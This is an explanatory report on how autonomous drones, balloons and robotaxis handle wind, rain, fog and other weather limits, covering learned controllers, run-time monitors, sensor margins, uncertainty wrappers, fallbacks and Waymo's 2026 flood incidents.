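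The formula assumes that the disturbance depends only on the machine's state, including its position. A gust breaks this assumption. So did a fan that the researchers turned on while a small quadcopter was learning to fly up and down near the ground. Without a check on the bound, the disturbance could drive the drone into the ground even while it followed a supposedly safe control rule. When the program checked the bound, it detected that the measurements no longer fitted the model and shrank the region it treated as safe, and the drone moved away from the disturbance.

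Moving away from strong wind works when the wind is local. If wind could push the delivery drone up to 0.25 metres per step everywhere, the drone could drift 1.25 metres, and no part of its corridor would be invariant. It would then have to land or find more room.

### Wind uncertainty as an input

Engineers can also give the learned controller itself an estimate of the wind and of how uncertain that estimate is. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues did this for Loon, Alphabet's former balloon company, in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020). A Loon balloon had no propulsion against the wind, so it changed height to find a wind that would keep it near a station on the ground. Wind was therefore its means of steering as well as a source of error.

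Forecasts for the stratosphere are often wrong, and measurements are sparse. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, the system combined forecasts with readings from the balloon and others nearby using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. Suppose the estimated wind is the same at two heights, but another balloon recently measured one of them and only a forecast covers the other. A controller that receives the uncertainty can learn to prefer the measured wind, or to visit the other height to find out more. Bellemare and colleagues also added random noise to the wind data in training, so that the controller practised in many plausible winds.

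Flight tests of the controller included a 39-day experiment over the Pacific. According to figures AI Business quotes from the paper, the learned controller kept a balloon within 50 kilometres of its station 55.1 per cent of the time, against 40.5 per cent for the earlier system. *How to Drive a Balloon* gives a smaller gain for real flights, in which the balloon stayed on target 7 per cent more often. Both gains are in average performance, which suits a balloon because it can drift away and return later.

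In a later balloon study, *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schuler and Kiselev (2025) trained a controller in simulation on winds built from past weather-balloon soundings. They also scored each forecast by the diversity of its winds and compared the scores with the controller's success in different seasons. A balloon's environmental constraint might therefore require enough different wind directions at different heights, rather than set a maximum wind speed.

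A small drone can estimate wind without a wind sensor, because it has to tilt and use more power to hold its position in wind. Al Tasim and Sun's estimator uses the last six seconds of the drone's motion and motor commands, and its typical error in level flight was 0.40 m/s. Their controller receives this estimate but not its uncertainty. When they set the trained network's wind inputs to zero, its average error rose from 0.68 to 0.98 metres. This comparison, which they call conservative, may overstate the value of the estimate, because a network trained without wind inputs might have done better than 0.98 metres. During climbs in weak wind, the estimate raised the error slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41 metres. Giving the network the uncertainty as well might help there, because it could learn when to ignore the estimate.

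*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) argues that designers have to account for wind while training a learned controller, because they cannot add a wind model afterwards. They can vary the training winds, add a wind estimate to the inputs, or change how the reward weighs control effort against resistance to gusts, and each choice affects how much wind the controller can withstand.

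### Hard and probabilistic bounds

The corridor calculation gives a hard bound that holds for every sequence of pushes in the disturbance set, even if the wind pushes in the same direction with full force at every step. Real wind rarely does that, so a probabilistic bound can permit more flying.

Suppose the pushes at different steps are independent and that every value from $-cw^2$ to $cw^2$ is equally likely. The standard deviation of the drone's distance from its path is then

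$$\sigma_e = \frac{cw^2}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}} \approx 0.96\,cw^2.$$

For the plain controller at 13.2 m/s, this is about 0.33 metres, and the drone is outside its corridor for roughly one step in a thousand. An operator who accepts that might raise the limit from 10 to 13.2 m/s. But the increase depends entirely on the assumptions about the wind. Gusts commonly last for many steps, and a long enough push in one direction at 13.2 m/s would carry the drone 1.74 metres from its path.

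Thom Badings, Nils Jansen and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require engineers to assume disturbances follow a particular distribution, such as the bell curve. In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021), they apply it to a simulated delivery drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. As they explain in AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022), a program first divides the drone's possible positions and velocities into regions. It then uses recorded or simulated disturbances to estimate how likely each action is to take the drone from one region to another.

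A finite sample cannot determine such a probability exactly, so the program calculates a lower and an upper limit for it. A verification tool then looks for the controller with the best chance of success if the true probabilities are the least favourable ones within these limits. The result is a claim such as "with high confidence, the drone reaches the target safely with a probability above 75 per cent". That threshold is far too low for deliveries over people, but the experiment shows how the method works.

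The controller took a short, narrow path between the obstacles in weak turbulence and a longer, safer route around them in strong turbulence. An environmental constraint could therefore set a wind limit for each route instead of grounding the drone altogether. The longer version of the work, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), also shows that replacing the limits on the probabilities with single estimates made the calculated chance of success much higher than the drone's actual one.

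Errors in these probabilities accumulate over a flight. The example flight has 64 steps. If the risk were the same and independent at every step, a 75 per cent chance of completing the flight safely would allow a failure risk of only 0.45 per cent per step. The guarantee also applies only to turbulence like that in the samples.

*Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024) handles some of this uncertainty by guarding against every distribution within a chosen distance of the expected one. In its simulated drone landings, this method controlled the final position better in strong turbulence, although the drone's path varied more on the way down. Engineers still have to choose the distance, which involves the same trade-off between caution and freedom as choosing the width of a hard bound.

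A hard bound makes sense for the delivery drone when it flies beside a wall, because leaving the corridor even once could cause a crash. In open air, leaving it briefly uses only a little more time and battery charge, so a probabilistic bound is better suited there.

### Do adaptive controllers make wind limits obsolete?

In steady wind, a controller that can learn the wind during flight may not need a limit based on its training winds. Suppose an idealised version of the delivery drone has a compensator that cancels the wind's push completely, but five steps late. In a steady 14 m/s wind, the remaining push soon falls to zero and the drone can hold its path, whereas the plain controller could drift almost 2 metres.

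If the wind jumps from 4 to 14 m/s in a single step, the compensator keeps cancelling the old wind, which leaves a push of 0.36 metres at each of the next five steps. The drone ends up 1.21 metres from its path, outside the corridor. Adaptation has replaced the limit on steady wind, at least at these speeds, with a limit on how sharply the wind can change. The $\dot a$ term in Neural-Fly's error bound reflects the same dependence.

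Neural-Fly performed well in smoothly varying wind. When the wind rose and fell between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s about every six seconds, its mean error was 6.9 centimetres, compared with 28.2 centimetres for the conventional nonlinear controller. This is good evidence that an adaptive controller can follow a changing wind, but smooth changes are easier to follow than sudden gusts.

Adaptation cannot give a drone more thrust than its motors can produce. An earlier estimate put the maximum steady wind for the invented drone at about 22 m/s. At 23 m/s, the wind would push the drone 9 centimetres per step more than the motors could counter, and the drone would leave its corridor after 12 steps. Feedback could not prevent this, because pulling the drone back also takes thrust. O'Connell and colleagues leave flight near the motors' limits to further research.

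Adaptation can also make control worse. *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025) used a drone fixed to a stand in real wind to test a neural network that adapts during operation. A well-configured network reduced the error in the drone's tilt, but one whose building blocks overlapped too much could not capture local features of the disturbance, and the control became unstable. In *MetaTune* (2026), an adaptive controller reduced the error by about 40 per cent in the most extreme tests, but a fixed controller did as well or slightly better at low speed in weak wind.

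A controller that changes in flight may also no longer be the one that engineers tested. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) addresses this by checking each newly learned model before the controller uses it. The experiments include a hover in a 5 m/s wind and a flight through the disturbed air behind an obstacle. In *GustPilot* (2026), a learned policy only chooses the velocity of a 50-gram drone, and a conventional controller that corrects for measured disturbances carries out the command. The drone flew in fan-driven wind of up to 7 m/s. Both arrangements make learned control easier to trust, but the experiments used winds well below those in which a delivery company would want a higher limit.

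The claim is therefore only partly right. If a drone adapts well, the wind it was trained in can be a poor basis for its limit, and a higher limit may be justified. The constraint still needs a limit on gusts and a minimum for spare thrust, and the drone needs to be tested near both. Gust limits matter especially near buildings, where a drone can meet a sudden change even in steady wind. In Zhang and Geng's simulation of a 10 m/s wind blowing towards a wall, the sideways force on a hovering drone was 0.4 newtons half a metre from the wall and 2.8 newtons at 5 metres. A delivery drone leaving a sheltered courtyard could meet a sevenfold increase in force within a few seconds, although the weather report would show no gust.

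## Checking the conditions during operation

A limit on gusts or spare thrust protects a drone only if something checks it during flight. A run-time monitor does this by comparing a value from a sensor or weather feed with the limit. Depending on the result, the drone continues, restricts its operation or starts its fallback.

The hypothetical delivery drone needs all three responses. With figures that are again invented, suppose it flies with its learned compensator in wind below 8 m/s, uses only the plain controller from 8 to 10 m/s, and lands in stronger wind. A monitor can also act on a single component, as with the rule that marks the helicopter's weight estimate as invalid.

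*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, describes the same sequence for a robot. A monitor turns sensor data into an estimate of the robot's surroundings, and a separate rule decides whether that estimate lies inside the ODD. If not, the robot enters a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop. The paper requires the rule to be deterministic, so that the same estimate always produces the same decision and an investigator can reproduce it. It presents this as an engineering choice, because the theory would also permit a random element.

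Restricting the machine can also improve the measurement. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down and move closer if its vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The system may then be able to recognise the object.

### Delay, local wind and the return to service

A monitor's readings are always somewhat out of date. In a wind that rises steadily by 0.2 m/s per minute, the ten-minute mean is 1 m/s below the current wind speed. When the mean reaches 10 m/s, the drone is flying in 11 m/s, and if it needs three minutes to land, it touches down in 11.6 m/s. It would have to start landing at a mean of 8.4 m/s to be on the ground by the time the wind reaches 10 m/s. A one-minute mean lags by only 0.1 m/s, but it fluctuates more from one reading to the next.

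The reading may also come from the wrong place. If the wind in a gap between two blocks of flats is 1.3 times as fast as at the town's weather station, a drone in the gap meets 10.4 m/s when the station reports 8 m/s. The drone can estimate the wind around it from its tilt and motor power, but not the wind in a courtyard 300 metres ahead. It therefore makes sense to plan the route from the weather feed, with an allowance for known windy spots, and to use the onboard estimate as a check during the flight.

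The threshold for resuming normal operation should be lower than the one for leaving it. Suppose the drone stops at readings above 8.1 m/s and resumes at anything lower, the true wind stays at 8.1 m/s, and each minute's reading has a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s. Half the readings then fall on each side of the threshold, and the monitor switches between stopping and resuming about 30 times an hour. If the drone may resume only at readings below 6.5 m/s, it resumes wrongly only when a reading is more than two standard deviations too low, which happens about once in 44 readings. The monitor then switches between two and three times an hour. Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis. Resuming late is also less harmful than stopping late, because it delays a parcel rather than risking the loss of the drone.

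With hysteresis, a drone that is already flying may continue at a reading of 7 m/s, but one that has stopped may not resume flight. The rule is still deterministic, but an investigator needs a record of the drone's status as well as its readings.

### A margin for sensor error

The threshold of 8.1 m/s comes from a calculation. The true limit is 10 m/s, and the wind sensor's error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s. The operator accepts a 1 per cent risk that the wind exceeds the limit when the reading is at the threshold. In a normal distribution, 1 per cent of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is

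$$r^* = 10 - 2.326 \times 0.8 \approx 8.1 \text{ m/s}.$$

An earlier calculation subtracted the largest possible error instead. That isn't available here, because a normal distribution has no largest value.

The result assumes, among other things, that the sensor is unbiased. If it reads 0.5 m/s too low on average, perhaps because the drone's body shelters it, the risk at the threshold rises from 1 to about 4.5 per cent. The result also assumes that the spread of errors is the same in strong wind as in the light wind where a technician may have measured it.

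The calculation also assumes that, before the reading, all wind speeds in this range were equally likely. Over a year in a sheltered town, each additional metre per second might instead be about 40 per cent less common than the one before. A reading of 8.1 m/s would then be more likely to be too high than too low, and the risk would be only about 0.3 per cent. If the pattern is reversed, as it might be when a storm front is arriving, the risk is about 2.7 per cent. A margin that is ample over the year can therefore be too small when a storm is approaching.

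The 1 per cent applies to a single reading, not to a whole flight. If the errors are independent from one minute to the next, three consecutive readings in a steady wind of 10 m/s will all fall below the threshold only once in a million times. But if the error comes from poor calibration, all three readings are wrong together, and repeating the measurement does not reduce the risk.

The margin also reduces flying time. In a true wind of 7.5 m/s, well within the limit, about 21 per cent of readings exceed the 8.1 m/s threshold. Halving the standard deviation to 0.4 m/s, about the typical error of Al Tasim and Sun's wind estimator in simulated level flight, would raise the threshold to 9.1 m/s. Averaging four independent readings would also halve the standard deviation, but it adds delay. The 8 m/s limit on the learned compensator needs the same margin, so with the original sensor the drone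 should switch to the plain controller at a reading of about 6.1 m/s.

### Missed hours and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 hours of operation, and conditions are outside the limits in 2 per cent of them. The monitor detects 95 per cent of those hours and raises a false alarm in 3 per cent of the hours within the limits.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 190 hours | 10 hours | 200 hours |
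| Within the limits | 294 hours | 9,506 hours | 9,800 hours |

About 61 per cent of the alarm hours are false, even though the monitor classifies 97 per cent of all hours correctly. Good hours are 49 times as common as bad ones, so even a small error rate on them produces more false alarm hours than there are bad hours in total. If only 0.2 per cent of hours were outside the limits, 19 alarm hours would be genuine and 299 false. A dispatcher who found that 94 per cent of alarms were false would probably start overriding them, and detecting 95 per cent of bad hours would then no longer protect anyone.

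The monitor is still useful because it cuts the time spent flying in forbidden conditions from 200 hours to 10, though it also loses 3 per cent of the good hours. Whether that is enough depends on which 10 hours it misses. Missed hours at 10.1 m/s hardly matter. But the monitor fails in the conditions that made it necessary if it misses all the hours of freezing fog because the sensor ices up.

### When a learned component checks the weather

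The National Academies warn of a circularity in cars that detect fog with computer vision. Designers add fog detection because learned vision is unreliable in bad weather, but the detection itself relies on learned vision.

Manchingal (2025) tested how well networks recognise weather from a vehicle's camera in her doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning*. On almost 40,000 road images in six classes, a standard network was right 71.5 per cent of the time and her own design 76.3 per cent. These figures probably understate how well the networks would do as monitors, because the classes include both "clear" and "sunny", and both "cloud" and "overcast", and confusing those pairs would rarely matter. But overall accuracy doesn't show how often a network missed rain.

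The standard network was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, averaging 0.89 and 0.98. Manchingal's network averaged 0.55 and 0.97, which makes it easier to send doubtful images to a fallback. She also trained both networks on 3,468 images from a racing team's test tracks and tested them on road images of sunny, rainy and cloudy weather. The standard network was right 63.8 per cent of the time and hers 75.5 per cent. They had scored 83.4 and 96.4 per cent on track images, with five classes, so a weather detector also has its own operating domain.

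The circularity remains if the system detects unfamiliar images in general instead of particular kinds of weather. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training task requires. Training only on dry days does not require a network to represent droplets on a lens, so an image with droplets may produce nearly the same internal values as one without. A novelty detector that uses those values would then not flag the image.

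The two learned parts may also fail on the same images. Suppose a fog detector misses 5 per cent of foggy images and the landing-pad detector is wrong on 20 per cent of all foggy images. If the errors are independent, both parts fail on 1 per cent of foggy images. If the pad detector is wrong on every image the fog detector misses, both fail on 5 per cent. The overlap is likely to be large if the two networks share a camera and had similar training data.

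Engineers can avoid this circularity with an instrument that doesn't depend on learning, such as a rain sensor or a meter that measures how much light the air scatters. They can also compare several sensors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a vehicle that predicts each sensor's output from its model of the surroundings. Small differences across all the sensors support the model. A large difference in one sensor or one group of related sensors needs a different response from a difference in many at once. For example, if only the drone's camera output differed from the prediction, a dirty lens would be a likely cause.

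### Physical conditions, images and network internals

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026, compares three kinds of monitor on the runway-detection task described earlier. An ODD monitor checks the physical conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether inputs resemble the training data. The third kind, which the paper calls out-of-model-scope, checks a network's outputs or intermediate values for signs of failure.

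The researchers trained a small version of the YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They had first removed more than a third of the available training images because the aircraft's position or attitude lay outside the ODD. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A result counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one, or reported a runway where there was none.

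Their ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach cone. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The third monitor recorded the network's internal values during correct detections in training, enclosed them in boxes, and rejected detections whose values fell outside the boxes.

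The first three columns of figures in the table are percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the images the monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
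| Network internals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors complement one another, as the paper emphasises, and together catch about half the errors. However, they also reject 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting 41 per cent at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. Among the accepted images, the error rate falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. This weak result matters less for the position monitor, because its purpose is to enforce the stated conditions, not to predict errors. The researchers consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

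In a second experiment they altered the test images with fog, blur, noise and other effects at three levels of severity.

| Added effect | Detector wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct results rejected | Internal monitor: errors caught | Internal monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
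| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The image monitor worked almost as a fog detector, rejecting 95 per cent of images with heavy fog, although the runway detector was still right on 71 per cent of them. The internal monitor did much worse. In heavy noise it caught fewer than 5 of the 82 percentage points of error, perhaps because the noise disturbed the values it relies on. The researchers therefore recommend filtering out abnormal images first and using the internal monitor on the rest.

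The position monitor could not detect the fog in this experiment because the dataset contained no weather readings and the added fog left the aircraft's position and attitude unchanged. The written ODD excluded fog, and a physical monitor with a visibility sensor could have enforced that part of it.

An output monitor can also be based on a safety calculation instead of statistics. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose basing one on their weakest assumption, the small set of rules on sequences of estimates. A program checks the taxiing aircraft's estimates one by one and raises an alarm when a sequence breaks the rules. It needs no weather sensor and ignores harmless errors. However, because the rules are the least demanding ones, an alarm may leave the fallback very little time to act.

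### Ordinary data in forbidden weather

Weather outside a system's permitted limits can still produce data that looks normal. The image monitor accepted 60 per cent of the runway images with light fog. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejected 19.4 per cent of the blurred images, compared with 19.1 per cent of the unaltered ones. This blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measured. Some conditions hardly affect an image. The delivery drone's camera may record the same sharp picture of a lawn at −15 °C as at −5 °C, even though the lower temperature is outside the drone's limits and weakens its battery.

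The monitor also rejected 19.1 per cent of the unaltered images, which had no added fog, rain or blur, and the detector was right on most of those it rejected. On a calm, mild day, the delivery drone might fly over a courtyard newly paved in white stone that is brighter than anything in the training set. Rejecting that image would be reasonable, because nobody has shown that the pad detector works at that brightness. But a dispatcher who took the alarm as a sign of bad weather would check the forecast and find nothing wrong.

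A check on physical conditions and a check on images detect different problems, so neither can replace the other. An operator who uses both should record which one raised each alarm. Repeated image alarms in permitted weather suggest that the training data have a gap or that the operational design domain lacks a variable.

### Constraints that the machine can check

A condition that no sensor can measure is of little use during a flight. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls for introspective environment modelling, in which designers identify assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor efficiently while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but the paper accepts that designers may have to choose stronger ones that the system can monitor and people can understand.

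Let $y$ stand for the sensor readings. With $C$ and $e$ as before, the machine may operate only when $y$ belongs to

$$Y = \{\,y : \text{every } e \text{ that could produce } y \text{ lies in } C\,\}.$$

Poor sensors make $Y$ small, because each reading could come from many different conditions.

The drone has no sensor for freezing drizzle, but it could carry a thermometer and a humidity sensor, since freezing drizzle comes with damp air near or below freezing. The engineers could forbid flight whenever the temperature is below 1 °C and the humidity is above 90 per cent, but this rule would also ground the drone in safe weather. If such hours make up 6 per cent of the year and freezing drizzle falls in 0.3 per cent, the drone stays on the ground for 19 harmless hours to avoid each dangerous one. A drizzle sensor that recovered most of those harmless hours might soon pay for itself.

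*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* reports that monitorable assumptions had been extracted in simple cases and that a practical method needed more research. Later work applies the idea to operational design domains (ODDs). *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, cites a 2022 paper by Torfah, Seshia and colleagues on learning ODDs that a system can monitor.

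### Uncertainty wrappers

A yes-or-no check does not distinguish conditions just inside the limits from ideal ones. An uncertainty wrapper estimates the probability that a component's current output is wrong. It surrounds the learned model and needs no access to the model's internal values. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed the idea, and Kläs and Sembach introduced it in 2019 using the example of traffic-sign recognition.

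*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a way to estimate a component's error rate during operation. A scope model checks whether the component is being used where its designers intended, for example by comparing satellite coordinates with a country's borders. A quality model collects factors that make the task harder, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree then groups permitted conditions that have similar error rates. Engineers calibrate each group's rate on data not used to build the tree, and add a margin to get an upper bound at a chosen confidence level.

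If $p$ is the chance of being out of scope and $q$ the chance of an error within scope, one cautious way to combine them is to count all use outside the scope as an error:

$$u = p + (1 - p)\,q.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent and $q$ at 0.2 per cent, $u$ is about 1.2 per cent, and most of that comes from doubt about the scope. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* gives a traffic-sign example in which the network's own confidence is 99.99 per cent. The wrapper's upper bound on the chance of error is 0.2, 1.7 and 100 per cent in three different cases.

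Checking conditions during operation allows a system to spend more time in service. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* notes that a system with an uncertainty estimate for the current situation need not always assume the worst case. The delivery drone might accept a small landing pad on a clear morning but only large ones in light rain.

Wrappers still have the earlier problems. The quality model may get its rain reading from a rain sensor or from a neural network trained to detect rain, and using the network brings back the circularity. The decision tree has sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian at 15.1 metres can get a very different estimate from one at 14.9 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated pedestrians. All reduced the jumps, and random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising, but the results were harder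 to interpret. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) adds a memory of recent outputs, so the estimate no longer depends on a single image.

The probability of use outside the scope can also rise as the system ages. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) considers a stop-sign detector built for Germany. Over time, vehicles may cross into France, and Germany may change the design of its signs. The paper uses fleet records and past changes to signs to estimate how much the probability rises.

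In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues estimate scope compliance from the images themselves. They measure the statistical distance between a batch of 50 recent images and the training set, then convert it into an estimate from 0 to 1 using a curve fitted to calibration data. The calibration batches mixed traffic sign images containing artificial fog and frost with unaltered images.

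With one of the six distance measures and a threshold of 0.5, the method correctly rejected 11 batches spoiled by fog and frost and missed one. When snow replaced fog, it rejected 14 batches, 7 of them wrongly, and missed 3. The check was therefore less reliable in unfamiliar weather. The standard was also lenient, since a batch counted as acceptable if the network got more than half its signs right.

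Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* gives two further examples. For traffic signs, the estimate was at most 0.11 on ordinary batches and at least 0.88 on photographs of house numbers, which are easy to tell apart because house numbers are not signs. For person detection, the estimate was at most 0.15 on ordinary batches and between 0.43 and 0.47 on street scenes, which were the out-of-scope data. The method separated the two groups clearly, but a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted every street scene, so each application needs its own threshold.

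Batches are also hard to use on the delivery drone. At ten images a second, the drone collects 50 images in five seconds, but they all show the same garden. Such a batch could differ greatly from a training set of many gardens, regardless of the weather. A batch with one image from each of 50 deliveries would avoid this problem, but it would reveal a change in the weather only after most of the deliveries were over.

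### Fallbacks have limits too

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) notes that a vehicle that leaves its ODD has to reach a safe state. This can be hard. A car can often stop at the roadside, but a drone has to stay under control until it lands.

Changing the configuration is sometimes better than stopping. Fraunhofer IKS's *New approach to mitigate the unknown environmental impact on perception* (2023) describes software that learns which perception components perform well in which conditions, then switches between them as rain, snow or fog sets in. The institute reports that this made perception ten times more reliable in one driving example. The software can still choose the wrong components if the monitor misidentifies the current conditions.

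The fallback has to work in the conditions that trigger it. In the rising-wind example, the drone that waited for a ten-minute mean of 10 m/s landed in a wind of 11.6 m/s, beyond the plain controller's limit. The engineers must either trigger the landing earlier or show that the controller can land safely in that wind. An operator who pauses the whole service before a storm avoids some of these landings, but not those caused by a local gust.

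Fog can make the fallback impossible. If the drone responds to fog by landing early, it needs its camera to find a clear spot, but the fog has disabled the camera. It could instead climb and fly back to a depot with a radio beacon, if the monitor raises the alarm while the battery still has enough charge for the return.

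## Weather limits in service: who sets them and how they have held

Most autonomous systems in use work only under restrictions, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of a five-day workshop in June 2024. The researchers illustrate the claim with a diagram but give no count of systems to support it, so it rests on the considered opinion of about 30 specialists. The restrictions they describe include much besides weather. They treat a hospital triage assistant as restricted because it has not yet worked with real patients, and a solar-farm robot as restricted because a fence surrounds its site.

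Farrell and colleagues regard many such restrictions as sensible engineering choices and find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses. Those buildings keep out the weather, but an operator who moves the same technology outdoors needs a weather limit and has to decide whether to publish it.

### Published limits on wind and temperature

Small drones have the clearest published limits. The Chinese manufacturer DJI rates its Mavic 3 camera drone for wind of up to 12 m/s and temperatures from −10 to 40 °C. It rates the larger Matrice 30, an industrial model, for temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and wind of up to 15 m/s in flight, but only 12 m/s during take-off and landing. Wind of 15 m/s exerts 56 per cent more force than wind of 12 m/s. The lower limit near the ground makes sense because the drone has less room to drift there.

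These figures describe the whole aircraft. The Mavic's obstacle-sensing cameras also need a surface with a clear pattern and more than 15 lux of light, roughly what a street lamp provides. A pilot who checks only wind and temperature could therefore fly at night within the aircraft's limits but without working obstacle sensing. The wind ratings, like the 15 m/s limit in the Capri trial of automated vehicles in London, also lack an averaging period and a gust value.

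Limits for cars are usually vaguer. Mercedes-Benz described the conditions for Drive Pilot, its system for motorway traffic jams, in California and Nevada as daylight and clear weather. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told AccuWeather that its cars can handle heavy rain but that it may pause service when rain is intense or flash floods are possible, and gave no rainfall figure (*Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, and in November it was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*).

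In *Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (2021), Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues compared drones' wind, temperature and rain limits with worldwide weather records to estimate how long the drones could fly each day. The median was 5.7 hours for a common drone and 20.4 for a weather-resistant one. Restricting flights to daylight reduced these figures to 2.0 and 12.3 hours. The medians include oceans and polar regions, where there is little demand for deliveries, so an operator in a mild, dry town could fly for much longer. The gap between the two kinds of drone explains why manufacturers work to widen drones' weather limits.

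### Waymo and the floods of 2026

In December 2025, Waymo paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area and told riders it was because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*).

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater, which swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The car was on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, and it slowed down but kept going.

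Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The company owned all the vehicles and had already applied the restrictions, so none had to be taken to a garage.

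Those restrictions were only an interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (NHTSA, 2026), the regulator noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and it required the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. Waymo told Transport Topics that it was refining its operations during intense rain and working on further software safeguards.

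On 20 May, while the interim remedy was in force, a journalist from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution rode in a Waymo car that drove through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Video from the same storms showed a Waymo stalled on North Avenue in Atlanta with water near its headlights. The company then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Waymo had resumed service in some of those cities by the time AccuWeather published its report.

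The next major failure came on 18 November in San Francisco, where 58.7 millimetres of rain fell downtown in one day, nearly the city's average for all of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, as Infobae reported in *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The company suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. By the mayor's count, at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger sat in a stopped car at a flooded junction for half an hour until Waymo's staff moved it to the right-hand lane by remote control.

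Reports differ on how far the suspension reached. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) limits it to the city, while CBS News's *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* says it covered the Bay Area. The wider account is probably right, since World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* lists San Francisco, the middle of the Peninsula and the South Bay as affected. Service resumed the next morning.

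Five days after those strandings, Waymo stopped service before the weather arrived. It announced on Sunday 22 November that it would pause service throughout the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on Monday, citing forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). It also parked its robotaxis in Los Angeles during a storm on 1 December. Serve Robotics kept its hundreds of delivery robots off the city's pavements that day, the Los Angeles Times reported in *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026).

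### Missing, undetected or not acted on

A weather limit can fail because it omits a dangerous condition, because the condition goes undetected, or because the machine or its operator detects it and carries on. Engineers fix the first failure by adding the condition to the limits, the second by fitting a better sensor or weather feed, and the third by changing the decision rule. In a robotaxi service, each failure can occur in the individual car, which responds to the water in front of it, or in the control centre, which decides whether any cars should be on the road.

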